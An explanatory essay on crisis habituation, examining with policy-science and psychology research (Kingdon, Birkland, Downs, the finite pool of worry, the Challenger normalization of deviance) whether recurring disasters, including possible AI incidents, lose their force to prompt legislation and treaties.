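# Crisis habituation: why recurring disasters lose political force

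## How a disaster acquires political force and how that force is measured

Crisis habituation is the idea that people and governments respond less and less to the same kind of disaster as it recurs. Few people doubt that a single disaster can push a neglected problem in front of legislators, but the effect of repeated disasters is much less clear. Each new flood or shooting might add to the pressure for action, or the public might lose interest a little sooner each time. The answer matters to anyone counting on the next disaster to bring reform, including some people who work on artificial intelligence. Their practical question is whether a steady run of moderate AI incidents (cases in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it) would weaken the pressure for an international agreement.

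A larger disaster does not always lead to larger reforms, as two American oil spills show. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and seventeen months later the United States enacted the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, credit the spill with ending a lengthy deadlock in Congress. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well released more than ten times as much oil as the tanker had. The House passed a bill that summer to tighten offshore drilling rules, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress enacted no overhaul on the scale of the 1990 act.

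The lack of a comparable law after the 2010 spill doesn't show that Americans had got used to oil spills. Any of three other factors could explain it, even if the public was just as horrified the second time. The 1990 act was still in force, so Congress had less left to legislate. The 2010 spill came from a rig rather than a tanker. The parties in Congress were also further apart than they had been twenty years earlier.

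### Problems, solutions and politics

Efforts to sort out such explanations usually start with John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. While working on health care and transport policy, Kingdon had noticed a pattern in how topics reached federal officials, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. In this literature, an agenda is the set of problems that officials or the public are giving serious attention to at a given time, and there are always far more problems than an agenda can hold.

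Kingdon described three parallel streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want policymakers to address. The policy stream contains the proposals that people inside and outside government have been working on, sometimes with no particular disaster in mind. The politics stream consists of who controls the government, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", which means what elected officials believe the public wants.

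Most problems come to light quietly, through statistics or evaluations of existing programs. Kingdon thought this often attracted too little attention, and that a problem usually needs "a little push". On his account, the push can come from a disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's personal experience.

For a push to become law, the three streams have to meet in a policy window, a short period when people are paying attention, a workable solution exists and politicians have reason to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention tends to jump to another problem before officials can design a response from scratch, so the solution often has to exist before the disaster does. This is why policy entrepreneurs are important. Kingdon used the term for people who spend years working on a proposal and, when a window opens, present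 it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles between 2014 and 2022 that applied Kingdon's multiple streams framework. They also report a standing complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. The idea of a policy window also risks being circular, because whenever a law passes, one can say afterwards that a window must have been open.

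Still, the account is useful for thinking about repeated disasters. A tenth disaster can fail to produce a law even if it alarms the public as much as the first did, because nobody has a proposal ready or because the party in power dislikes the one on offer. It can also produce a law when the public is fairly bored, if a bill is already drafted and has the votes. Dulled feeling is therefore only one possible explanation for inaction, and researchers need to rule out the others.

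### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from an earthquake to a senator's own illness. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined it more narrowly so that researchers could identify and measure such events. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, quote the definition in full, and each of its clauses excludes something.

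The event must be "sudden". A pandemic that experts have predicted and that builds up over weeks or months does not qualify, which is one reason DeLeo and colleagues deny COVID-19 the label. Suddenness also helps the people in charge, because if nobody could have foreseen the event, the blame shifts from human failure to bad luck.

The event can reasonably count as harmful "or revealing the possibility of future harms", so a near miss is enough. The harm falls, or could fall, on "a definable geographical area or community of interest", such as a stretch of coast or the people who fly on airliners. Victims who have something in common can find one another and organize. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", so officials have no time to settle on an explanation in private before they face questions.

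Birkland also added the word "potential" to "focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will focus attention. Many disasters bring a burst of bad press without changing what government is working on.

The remaining clause, which requires the event to be "relatively rare", is the awkward one. Birkland and Schwaeble's *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019) still describes focusing events as "sudden, rare, and harmful". But if rarity is part of the definition, a disaster that has become routine no longer seems to count as a focusing event, and the claim that focusing events lose their force when they become common risks being true by definition. A researcher who collects only rare events also excludes the cases that would test whether frequency matters.

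Whether a disaster is "relatively" rare, as in Birkland's definition, depends on the place or group considered. A mass shooting is rare in any one town but common in the United States as a whole. A flood that happens every thirty years is rare for a family but routine for an insurer. It makes sense to keep the rest of the definition but treat rarity as varying by case, so that one can ask how the response changes as disasters become more common.

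### Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises sharply and then fades. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and used the environment as his example. Simonpoli (2023) explains the cycle's five stages in a study guide for politics students.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists, but few people apart from its victims notice. Next comes alarmed discovery mixed with euphoric enthusiasm, when a striking event frightens the public, which suddenly becomes confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn how much money a solution would take and that it would change arrangements many of them benefit from. Interest then declines gradually. Some people lose heart, some see a threat to their own position and avoid thinking about the problem, and some get bored, often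 just as a newer problem begins to cause alarm. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, though interest occasionally revives.

Downs thought only some problems go this way. They tend to hurt a minority, so most people see no reminder of them in daily life. They also tend to arise from arrangements that benefit either the majority or a powerful few. And they lack the drama to stay in the news, which Downs thought much of the public consumes as entertainment.

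Some disasters fit this description better than others. An oil spill is the sort of problem Downs had in mind, because it ruins a few coastal towns while nearly everyone else goes on buying petrol. A pandemic fits less well, because it threatens almost everybody, and people who are ill or shut indoors don't need the news to remind them of it.

Downs worked from impressions, without data, so Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for some in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. From the *United States Government Manual*, they listed every founding, replacement and abolition of a federal organization that they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted the 2,071 events by policy area and decade. They reasoned that such changes usually require a law or something close to it, so each one shows that politicians cared enough to act. Budgets would have been a worse guide because they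 can grow without attracting attention.

Activity came in waves. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, though some peaks were much sharper than others. Environment and natural resources both peaked in the 1970s, but that decade accounted for two thirds of all the changes in environmental organizations and 29 percent of those in natural resources.

Downs also held that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps "a higher average level of attention, public effort and general concern" than one the public has yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood tested this claim and agreed. In the areas where they could compare the two periods, organizational activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

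That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only policy areas that peaked in the middle of the period can be compared before and after their peak, and Peters and Hogwood name just five. One of these is education, which by their table peaked in the 1970s and so has no "after". Their decades are also unequal. The "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which biases the comparison in Downs's favor. When their counts are converted to yearly rates, transportation had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and about 1.8 after it, so the effect disappears there. It remains in defense, international affairs and welfare. In defense, at least, the reason may be that the Cold War followed the Second World War and the problem had not gone away. Downs may well have been right that the level after a peak stays above the level before it, but the evidence here comes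 from three policy areas in one country.

Peters and Hogwood raise two doubts of their own that matter more for disasters. The first is that Downs left it unclear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government has acted. If legislators act while enthusiasm is high, they create an agency with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. The agency will not dissolve when the public gets bored, so later boredom does much less harm. The second doubt is whether crises follow the cycle in the way Downs's issues did. Peters and Hogwood observe that the Second World War could not be expected to fade away as it went through the cycle. Government still has to deal with a problem that keeps doing serious damage, however bored the public becomes.

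Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, collect other researchers' complaints that Downs did not spell out the mechanisms that drive the cycle, overlooked how attention depends on the way people define an issue, and neglected competition from other issues. The last complaint seems a little harsh, since a newer problem helps to displace the old one in Downs's fourth stage. But the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, whose 1988 work Nisbet and Huge draw on, took the idea further. They argued that newspapers and legislatures have a limited "carrying capacity", so unless it grows, a new problem on the agenda usually displaces another. It follows that a disaster may draw a weak response simply because it happened in a busy week.

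Downs describes what follows a single alarm, whereas habituation means that peak alarm declines from one disaster to the next. On a graph of news stories about floods over twenty years, Downs would expect every spike to fall away, and he could be right even if all the spikes were equally tall. If habituation were occurring, the fifth spike would be shorter than the first. A researcher who compares the week of each disaster with the months afterwards will find fading nearly every time, but cannot tell from that comparison whether repetition weakens the response.

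When coverage of a hazard stays higher after a disaster than it was before, the response to the next disaster can look steady or weaker depending on the baseline. Suppose a newspaper runs 5 stories a month on floods before the first big flood and 50 in the month it strikes. Coverage then settles at 20 stories a month and returns to 50 when a second flood strikes. The peak is the same, but the increase over the previous level has fallen by a third, from 45 stories to 30.

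### Five rungs, from a news story to a treaty

People who say that the public "no longer reacts" to some kind of disaster may mean that nobody reads about it, that nobody worries about it, or that nothing gets done. Each claim needs its own evidence. It helps to arrange the possible responses as a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What researchers count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
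| Attention | Internet searches and news stories | People may stop searching for a term once they know what it means; editors may tire of a subject before readers do |
| Concern | Answers to surveys, such as Gallup's question about the country's most important problem | A war or a recession crowds out problems that people still worry about |
| Official agenda | Speeches, hearings and bills in legislative records | Politicians can talk about a problem in order to block action on it |
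| Domestic law | Statutes, regulations and new agencies | A new law may only add money to an old program |
| International agreement | Treaty texts and lists of the states that have ratified them | States can accept weak duties, or sign a treaty and never ratify it |

To measure attention to disease outbreaks, DeLeo and colleagues searched the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times* for the names of five diseases, from 1995 to August 2020, and totaled the stories for each quarter. To measure the official agenda, they ran the same search on the *Congressional Record*, the account of what members say on the floor of Congress. One can compare each count with the number of people who caught the disease.

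Raw counts can mislead, because the total amount of news or legislation changes too. In Peters and Hogwood's figures, international affairs made up a slightly larger share of all changes to American government organizations in the 1960s than in the 1940s, 6 percent compared with 5. The number of changes in the field fell from 27 to 20 between those decades, so the count alone would suggest declining interest.

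The rungs are roughly in the order one would expect a response to climb them, but a response can stop at any of them. The StarLink affair, which Nisbet and Huge describe, stopped early. StarLink was a genetically modified maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that it had got into human food, sent some Taco Bell taco shells to a laboratory, and took the positive result to a reporter at the *Washington Post*. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide four days after the story ran. Other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and the developer, Aventis, dismissed the heads of its crop division and put the division up for sale.

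During the StarLink episode, press attention to plant biotechnology reached a historic high, yet public concern stayed minimal and regulation changed incrementally at most. Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to timing, since the story broke during a very close presidential race and then competed with the disputed vote count in Florida. They also note that editors mostly gave it to business and science reporters, who treated it as a matter for industry and regulators and never as a political scandal. Americans had not been through similar episodes before, so a gap between heavy coverage and low concern is not by itself a sign of habituation.

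Activity on a higher rung can also continue after activity on a lower one has subsided. Peters and Hogwood compared their counts with 79 Gallup polls taken between 1935 and 1981. In seven of the twelve policy areas that the polls covered, public concern and organizational activity peaked in the same decade. In four others, organizational activity peaked in the decade after concern did. Only in social welfare did it peak before concern. Decades are a coarse unit, as Peters and Hogwood admit, but a fall in concern this year is still weak evidence about what a legislature will do in the next five years.

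A disaster can reach the official agenda without leading to new law. School shootings, for example, reliably prompt debate in Congress but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested subjects, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem, partly to crowd out its opponents, so more attention may just mean more fighting. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists limited bandwidth, scarce resources and competing demands among the things that keep issues off the agenda, and warns that the opportunity to act can pass before anyone has enough evidence for a workable solution.

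Researchers who measure a disaster's political force by counting the laws that follow it also need to read those laws. DeLeo and colleagues caution that much legislation after disasters sends extra money to existing institutions without any assessment of whether the existing policy works.

A treaty, the top rung, is a long way from the others because it needs several governments to be willing at about the same time, and a disaster may have frightened only one of them. But diplomats do much of their work out of public view and may finish it long after news coverage has faded, so a treaty could depend less on sustained public excitement than a domestic law does. The relative importance of these two factors probably varies with the kind of disaster.

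### Response per event and accumulated concern

Writers on this subject often use habituation, disaster fatigue and normalization interchangeably, though the terms have different meanings. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without change. Disaster fatigue is a declining willingness to attend, care, give or comply after long or repeated exposure to disasters. Normalization occurs when people come to treat a harmful condition as ordinary, whether or not it has become less harmful.

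All three are compatible with growing pressure for action, because the response per event can shrink while accumulated concern grows. The response per event is the attention or action that one more disaster produces, and accumulated concern is the total that all the disasters so far have built up.

Suppose the first disaster adds 10 points to public concern and each later one adds a fifth less than the one before, so the additions are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. The fifth disaster adds less than half as much concern as the first. But if nobody forgets anything, accumulated concern is now nearly 34 points, more than three times what it was after the first disaster.

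People do forget, of course. If a fraction f of the existing concern drains away between one disaster and the next, then the total after disaster n is

C(n) = (1 − f) × C(n−1) + r(n),

where r(n) is the response to that disaster alone. With f at one half, the total runs 10, 13, 12.9, 11.6, 9.9. It rises at first, and by the fifth disaster it is back to about where the first one left it. If passing a law took 12 points, the best chance would come after the second or third disaster, even though each of those made less of an impression than the first. Bring the disasters closer together, so that less drains away in between, and the chance lasts longer.

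Real concern surely doesn't follow such a simple formula, but the arithmetic shows why a falling response per event isn't enough to tell whether repetition weakens the pressure for action. That also depends on how quickly people forget and how far apart the disasters are. The disasters compared should also be similar in size, because a smaller reaction to a smaller disaster isn't evidence of habituation.

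There is some evidence that legislators respond to a series of disasters rather than only the latest one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that single events tend not to open policy windows and that accumulated experience, including that of neighboring places, does more. If that holds generally, the first four floods in a decade may contribute a good deal to a law passed after the fifth, and a study that attributes each law to the latest disaster will misjudge the political effect of them all.

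## Why a repeated event may provoke a weaker response

If the fifth flood in a decade provokes a weaker response than the first, people may have grown numb to floods. But the fifth flood may also have taught them little that the first four hadn't, or an election that week may have distracted them. Donors may have run out of patience or money. These explanations are easy to confuse because they all produce the same decline. But they predict different responses to a flood that follows a long quiet period or is of an unfamiliar kind, so researchers can at least try to tell them apart.

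### Habituation and sensitization

The leaves of *Mimosa*, the "sensitive plant", fold when touched, but reopen and stop reacting if the touching continues. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, uses the plant and a single-celled pond creature that behaves similarly to show that habituation doesn't require a nervous system. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, so a plant that folded at every raindrop would photosynthesize much less.

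Psychologists still use a list of habituation's characteristics that Thompson and Spencer drew up in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* sets out for students. The response usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, like the imaginary series of 10, 8 and 6.4 points in the previous section. It recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, but a second round of repetition weakens it faster than the first did. The response also declines faster when the stimulus is weak or repeated rapidly. A strong stimulus of another kind can revive the response to the old one, an effect called dishabituation.

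These further effects distinguish habituation from muscle fatigue, which also weakens a response with repetition. If an animal stops reacting to one tone but jumps at a different one, its muscles are fine and it has habituated to the first tone.

Repetition can also strengthen a response. Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed in *Habituation* that a repeated stimulus sets off two independent processes, one that weakens the response (habituation) and one that strengthens it (sensitization), and that behavior reflects the balance between them. Their experiments on leg reflexes in cats with severed spinal cords and on the startle response in rats were consistent with this.

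Gershman gets both outcomes from one process. In this model, an organism receives noisy signals and estimates how intense the thing behind them really is. It reacts according to the probability that the true intensity is above a danger threshold:

y = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ),

where x̂ is the estimate, ψ is the threshold, σ is the remaining uncertainty and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each repetition shrinks σ. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. While σ is 1, the organism reacts with probability 0.31, because the danger might be worse than it seems. Once repetition has cut σ to 0.25, the probability is 0.02. But if the estimate is 1.5, the same gain in certainty raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.98. A mild stimulus becomes ignorable and a severe one becomes more alarming, and frequent repetition speeds up both changes.

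The laboratory evidence comes from conditions very unlike those of a national electorate, so it gives only weak support to the idea that small disasters dull the public while terrible ones sensitize it, though that idea may be right. In *The mechanism of dishabituation*, Steiner and Barry (2014) played volunteers ten identical tones, then a different one, then the original again, and recorded the electrical activity of their skin. The tones came 13 to 15 seconds apart. The longest-lasting effects on Gershman's list persist for hours, days or weeks. Major hurricanes may be years apart, which leaves plenty of time for a simple reflex to recover.

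Public responses to disasters differ from habituation in other ways too. Most people experience a distant disaster through news reports, so if an editor gives the fifth flood half the space, readers may react less without having habituated. The public also changes as children grow up and older people die, and a twenty-year-old voter can't have tired of the disasters of the 1990s. Unlike a reflex, a law also requires people to argue for it, draft it and vote on it.

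Researchers dispute what causes dishabituation. Groves and Thompson propose that the odd tone revives the old response through sensitization, a rise in the listener's general arousal. Steiner and Barry report that in their earlier experiments with neutral tones, the revival occurred independently of sensitization, which counts against this explanation. If general arousal also revives political concern, any national shock might make people care about floods again. Otherwise, the shock would have to change what they expect of floods.

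Habituation is therefore best treated as an analogy with testable predictions. If it applies to the public, the response should rebound after a long gap between disasters, then fall faster when they resume. It should also rebound when a different kind of disaster occurs, and decline least for the most severe disasters. A decline without these features could have many causes.

### Learning that leaves less to learn

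A calm person with a good memory would also react less to each new disaster. Suppose this person starts out thinking, without much confidence, that a certain kind of disaster happens about once a decade. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, the shape and the rate. The best estimate of the yearly frequency is the shape divided by the rate. A shape of 1 and a rate of 10 give an estimate of 0.1 events a year, and are roughly equivalent to having seen one event in ten years.

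Each disaster adds 1 to the shape, and each year that passes adds 1 to the rate. A disaster in the first year raises the estimate by 82 percent, to 2/11, or 0.18. If one then happens every year, the estimate keeps rising, but by less each time.

| Years, with one event in each | Estimated events per year | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | |
| 1 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 38% |
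| 5 | 0.40 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 1.5% |

The tenth disaster raises the estimate only from 0.526 to 0.55, so the news no longer surprises this person. But they now think such disasters are more than five times as frequent as they did at the start, and if concern follows the estimate, they are more concerned than ever. Someone who saw only their muted reaction might wrongly conclude that they no longer cared.

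An unexpectedly severe disaster brings the surprise back. Suppose the same person also believes that one disaster in 100 will be catastrophic, as firmly as if they had seen 100 disasters, one of them catastrophic. After ten moderate disasters in ten years, they estimate that 1 in 110 will be catastrophic. If the disaster in the eleventh year is catastrophic, that estimate rises to 2 in 111. Their estimate of how often disasters of any size occur rises by only about 4 percent, but their estimate of how often catastrophes occur more than doubles, from one every 200 years to one every 97.

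A disaster of a new kind has a similar effect because the person counts it separately. If the person also starts by estimating that the new kind happens about once a decade, the first one raises that estimate by 82 percent, no matter how many disasters of the old kind came before it.

So far this looks a lot like habituation, but the predictions differ after a pause. Suppose that after ten disasters in ten years there are none for the next ten. The estimate drifts down to 0.37, and a disaster in the following year raises it to 0.39, an increase of less than 6 percent. The ten years without disasters have restored almost none of the original surprise, whereas a habituated animal responds more strongly again after a rest.

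This contrast assumes that the true frequency never changes. In Gershman's model, the organism's world does change, so old evidence gradually stops being relevant and uncertainty grows again during a pause, which makes it sensible for the response to recover. People who think that floods are becoming more common, or that new defenses have made them less harmful, should also give less weight to what happened twenty years ago. A rebound after a gap is therefore consistent with either explanation, and only the absence of one clearly favors learning about a stable risk.

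A better test is to ask people how likely another disaster is and how much it frightens them. If they have only been learning, their estimate of the likelihood should be high and should rise slowly with each event. If their fear falls while that estimate stays the same, something other than learning is happening.

A disaster that keeps coming back could feel less alarming, even to someone who correctly thinks it has become more frequent, because it is no longer new. Weber (2006), reviewing research on why distant risks fail to alarm people, describes studies in which people judged 81 hazards on 15 characteristics. Two qualities accounted for much of the pattern in their judgments. "Dread" covers catastrophic consequences and a lack of control, while "unknown" covers how new and poorly understood the hazard is.

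Weber also notes that familiarity lowers the perception of risk, and gives the example of technical experts, who think nuclear power is much less risky than the general public does. This is weak evidence that exposure by itself calms people, because experts also know more about reactors, and people who are afraid of reactors presumably don't often choose to work with them.

### Competition for attention and worry

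An event may also get a weak response because of what else is happening at the time. Newspapers and legislatures run out of room, as described in the previous section. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, individuals also have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others.

Weber describes an experiment by Hansen and colleagues in which farmers in Argentina made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the weather and prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of unfavorable weather for the coming season. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about the weather and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about the weather also tended to worry less about politics, with a correlation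 of about −0.5.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a much larger test because it gave everybody a huge new worry at nearly the same time. Most studied whether the pandemic displaced concern about climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic displaced attention to climate change. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of links about climate change on Facebook fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the six months after.

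Britons' worry about climate change changed little in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

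That result goes against the hypothesis, though it isn't decisive. Someone can believe that a problem is serious without worrying about it, and Evensen and colleagues call for more direct measures of feeling. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, did ask about worry, in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. The same held for terrorism in an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020). Sisco and colleagues, who include Weber, conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

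*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022), however, found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, and that those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a later study of nearly 24 million posts, found the same pattern after controlling for climate disasters, media coverage and political events.

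These findings are compatible with the surveys if different people were tweeting about climate change. The most anxious users may have switched to the virus and left climate change to scientists and campaigners, who post about it whatever happens. The average climate tweet would then become calmer even if nobody had become less worried. The surveys are probably the better guide to worry, at least where the same people answered the same questions twice.

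In the 2025 study, the link between COVID-19 surges and calmer climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. Perhaps people responded less to each new wave of infection, so it displaced other subjects less. But vaccines and better information may also have made later waves actually less threatening.

The war in Ukraine is a harsher test than the pandemic. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much the war had changed their lives, and also reported how much they worried about harmful weather linked to climate change. About 56 percent of those who answered 10 were highly worried, compared with 44 percent of those who answered 5 or less. The gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and region. Those who answered 6 to 9 did not differ significantly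 from those who answered 5 or less.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only severe experiences sensitize people to other dangers. If so, the result resembles dishabituation more than displacement, because one shock has made people more responsive to a different threat. But the survey took place only once, so nobody knows how worried these people were before the invasion. Some people also tend to choose the end of any scale, and doing so on both questions would contribute to the same association.

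On the whole, competition is a good explanation for why an event gets less coverage but a poor one for why people stop being concerned. It also gives no reason for later events to do worse than earlier ones. If a fifth flood gets less coverage than the first only because it happened during a war, a sixth flood in a slow news week should get as much as the first. Once a researcher controls for other news, the number of previous floods should not affect coverage.

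Weber describes another process that does weaken the response to later events, the "single-action bias". People who worry about a danger are likely to take one step against it and much less likely to take a second, even when several steps would be sensible. In one study, farmers who could store grain as protection against a bad season were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. Weber proposes that the first step removes the feeling of danger, whether or not it removes the danger. A limited budget could explain the farmers' choices just as well.

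In a legislature, the bias would mean that the first disaster produces a law and later ones produce little, because members feel they have dealt with the matter. If this is the cause, rather than people growing used to disasters, the response should stay strong through any number of disasters until somebody acts, then drop even if the action was feeble.

### Tired audiences and tired donors

"Compassion fatigue" originally described nurses and therapists who had gone numb after years of working with suffering people. In the 1999 book *Compassion Fatigue*, the journalism scholar Susan Moeller applied the phrase to news audiences. Moeller argued that formulaic coverage of famines, wars and epidemics makes people feel they have seen it all before. Editors then look for stories that are more dramatic or deadly than the last, and drop those that aren't.

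Charities often blame disappointing appeals on compassion fatigue. On this account, seeing repeated suffering distresses viewers, who can do little about it and find relief in looking away. Unlike habituation, the process begins with people feeling too much. It should also spread across different kinds of disaster, so that a viewer tired of suffering turns away from floods and earthquakes alike, whereas a viewer habituated to floods can still respond strongly to an earthquake.

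Direct evidence that repetition has this effect on donors is weak. How much an appeal raises depends on the death toll, the country, the time of year and, above all, the coverage. No two disasters match on all of these, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate. Donors also have budgets. A household that sets aside a fixed sum for charity and gives most of it after an earthquake in January will give less after a flood in March, even if its concern for victims has not declined.

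Competition for attention can also be mistaken for fatigue. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) studied the American government's response to roughly 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that a disaster was less likely to receive American relief if it happened during the Olympic Games or at other times when there was a lot of competing news.

The surveys described above also give little support to the fatigue explanation. After three months of lockdown and almost continuous bad news, Evensen's respondents thought climate change was about as serious as they had before. The Ukrainians whose lives the war had changed most reported more worry about the weather, although a general exhaustion of concern should have reduced it. However, neither study measured giving, and it is easier to worry than to donate. Fatigue may affect what people do more than what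 they tell an interviewer, which is relevant to "pandemic fatigue", the declining willingness to keep following health rules.

A convincing test of compassion fatigue would follow the same donors through several similar disasters, with similar coverage, and check whether their giving recovers after a rest or a change of cause. Compassion fatigue plausibly describes how some people feel, but without such a test it is a shaky explanation for why the public as a whole gives less.

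### Near misses and the normalization of deviance

Sometimes an event weakens later responses because it turned out well. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, through luck, didn't. People often take a near miss as proof of safety instead of learning from the danger it revealed.

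*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space project whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Managers whose missions escaped failure by chance got ratings similar to those of managers whose missions succeeded, and significantly different from those of managers whose missions failed.

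In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley examined whether these participants were merely updating their estimate of the danger, and found that they felt safer without necessarily having lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate might be reasonable, as in the example with the Gamma distribution, because a run of near misses is some evidence that a system is robust. But simple learning cannot explain why people would feel safer when their estimate has not changed.

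A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is presented. Tinsley and colleagues found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as one that almost happened. After the same storm, people in a town can therefore be reassured if they hear that the roof held, or alarmed if they hear that the tree fell a meter from the bedroom.

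After a series of such escapes, an organization can come to accept the danger. The standard case is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers had found heat damage to the rings on earlier flights, and they used a heat-resistant putty as an additional sealant. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

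On flight after flight, damage appeared and officials acknowledged that it might be dangerous. Engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. No single step looked reckless, but at each review people compared the latest damage with what they had accepted the time before, when they should have compared it with the original design. Their standard of what was normal moved with recent experience, which is called a shifting baseline.

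Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, shows how NASA insiders came to accept repeated signs of trouble, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment." Vaughan rejects the idea that anyone was playing Russian roulette, because managers and engineers had analyzed the damage and believed it was safe to fly.

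Serious warnings were also hard to pick out because the shuttle produced so many. Vaughan's article *System Effects* explains that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental, and that every mission produced anomalies in many parts. Damaged O-rings therefore did not stand out as they do in hindsight. Neither did the pieces of foam that broke off the fuel tank on flight after flight, until one of them fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

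The Columbia accident shows that a disaster does not always cure complacency. After losing Challenger and its crew in 1986, NASA went through a presidential inquiry and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. Seventeen years later, it lost another crew after similar reasoning about a different part. NASA had not learned how it came to accept the danger of the O-rings, even though it now recognized that danger.

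Normalization has limits as an explanation of public opinion. Vaughan studied specialists who saw every anomaly and had to decide each time whether to fly. The public saw the explosion but not the damaged O-rings that came before it. Normalization is more likely to affect regulators, companies and emergency managers, who handle the small incidents that outsiders don't hear about. It should also depend on people escaping harm. Repeated floods may make a town complacent if they spare it, but probably not if each one destroys a street, or at least not for this reason.

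### When less fear is an improvement

A person who has learned which risks matter can reasonably stop worrying about the rest, so less alarm isn't always a failure. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction from interviews with 19 North Korean defectors who had lived in China without legal status. Their phones could expose them to the Chinese police, North Korean agents or an employer, and many at first avoided almost everything digital.

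Those who had been in China for at least three years were generally less afraid than the newcomers. Two had learned about digital security, from training or other sources, and now took specific precautions instead of feeling a general dread. Six had relaxed because nothing bad had happened, although they understood the dangers no better than before. One of them, who had posted nothing and added no contacts for two years, "just got less scared as time went on". Meng and colleagues call the first change adaptive habituation and the second erosive habituation.

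These six were reassured because nothing had visibly gone wrong, but that was poor evidence of safety. A phone company's records can sit unused for years before someone looks at them, so an action that causes no harm today may cause a great deal later. The longer the delay between a mistake and its consequences, the weaker the evidence from a year without incident.

Another long-term resident, having suffered severe persecution in North Korea, had stayed highly vigilant and found it exhausting. This person wanted to learn which behaviors were really dangerous to lighten the burden. This is only one interview, but it suggests that a person may stay careful despite being tired.

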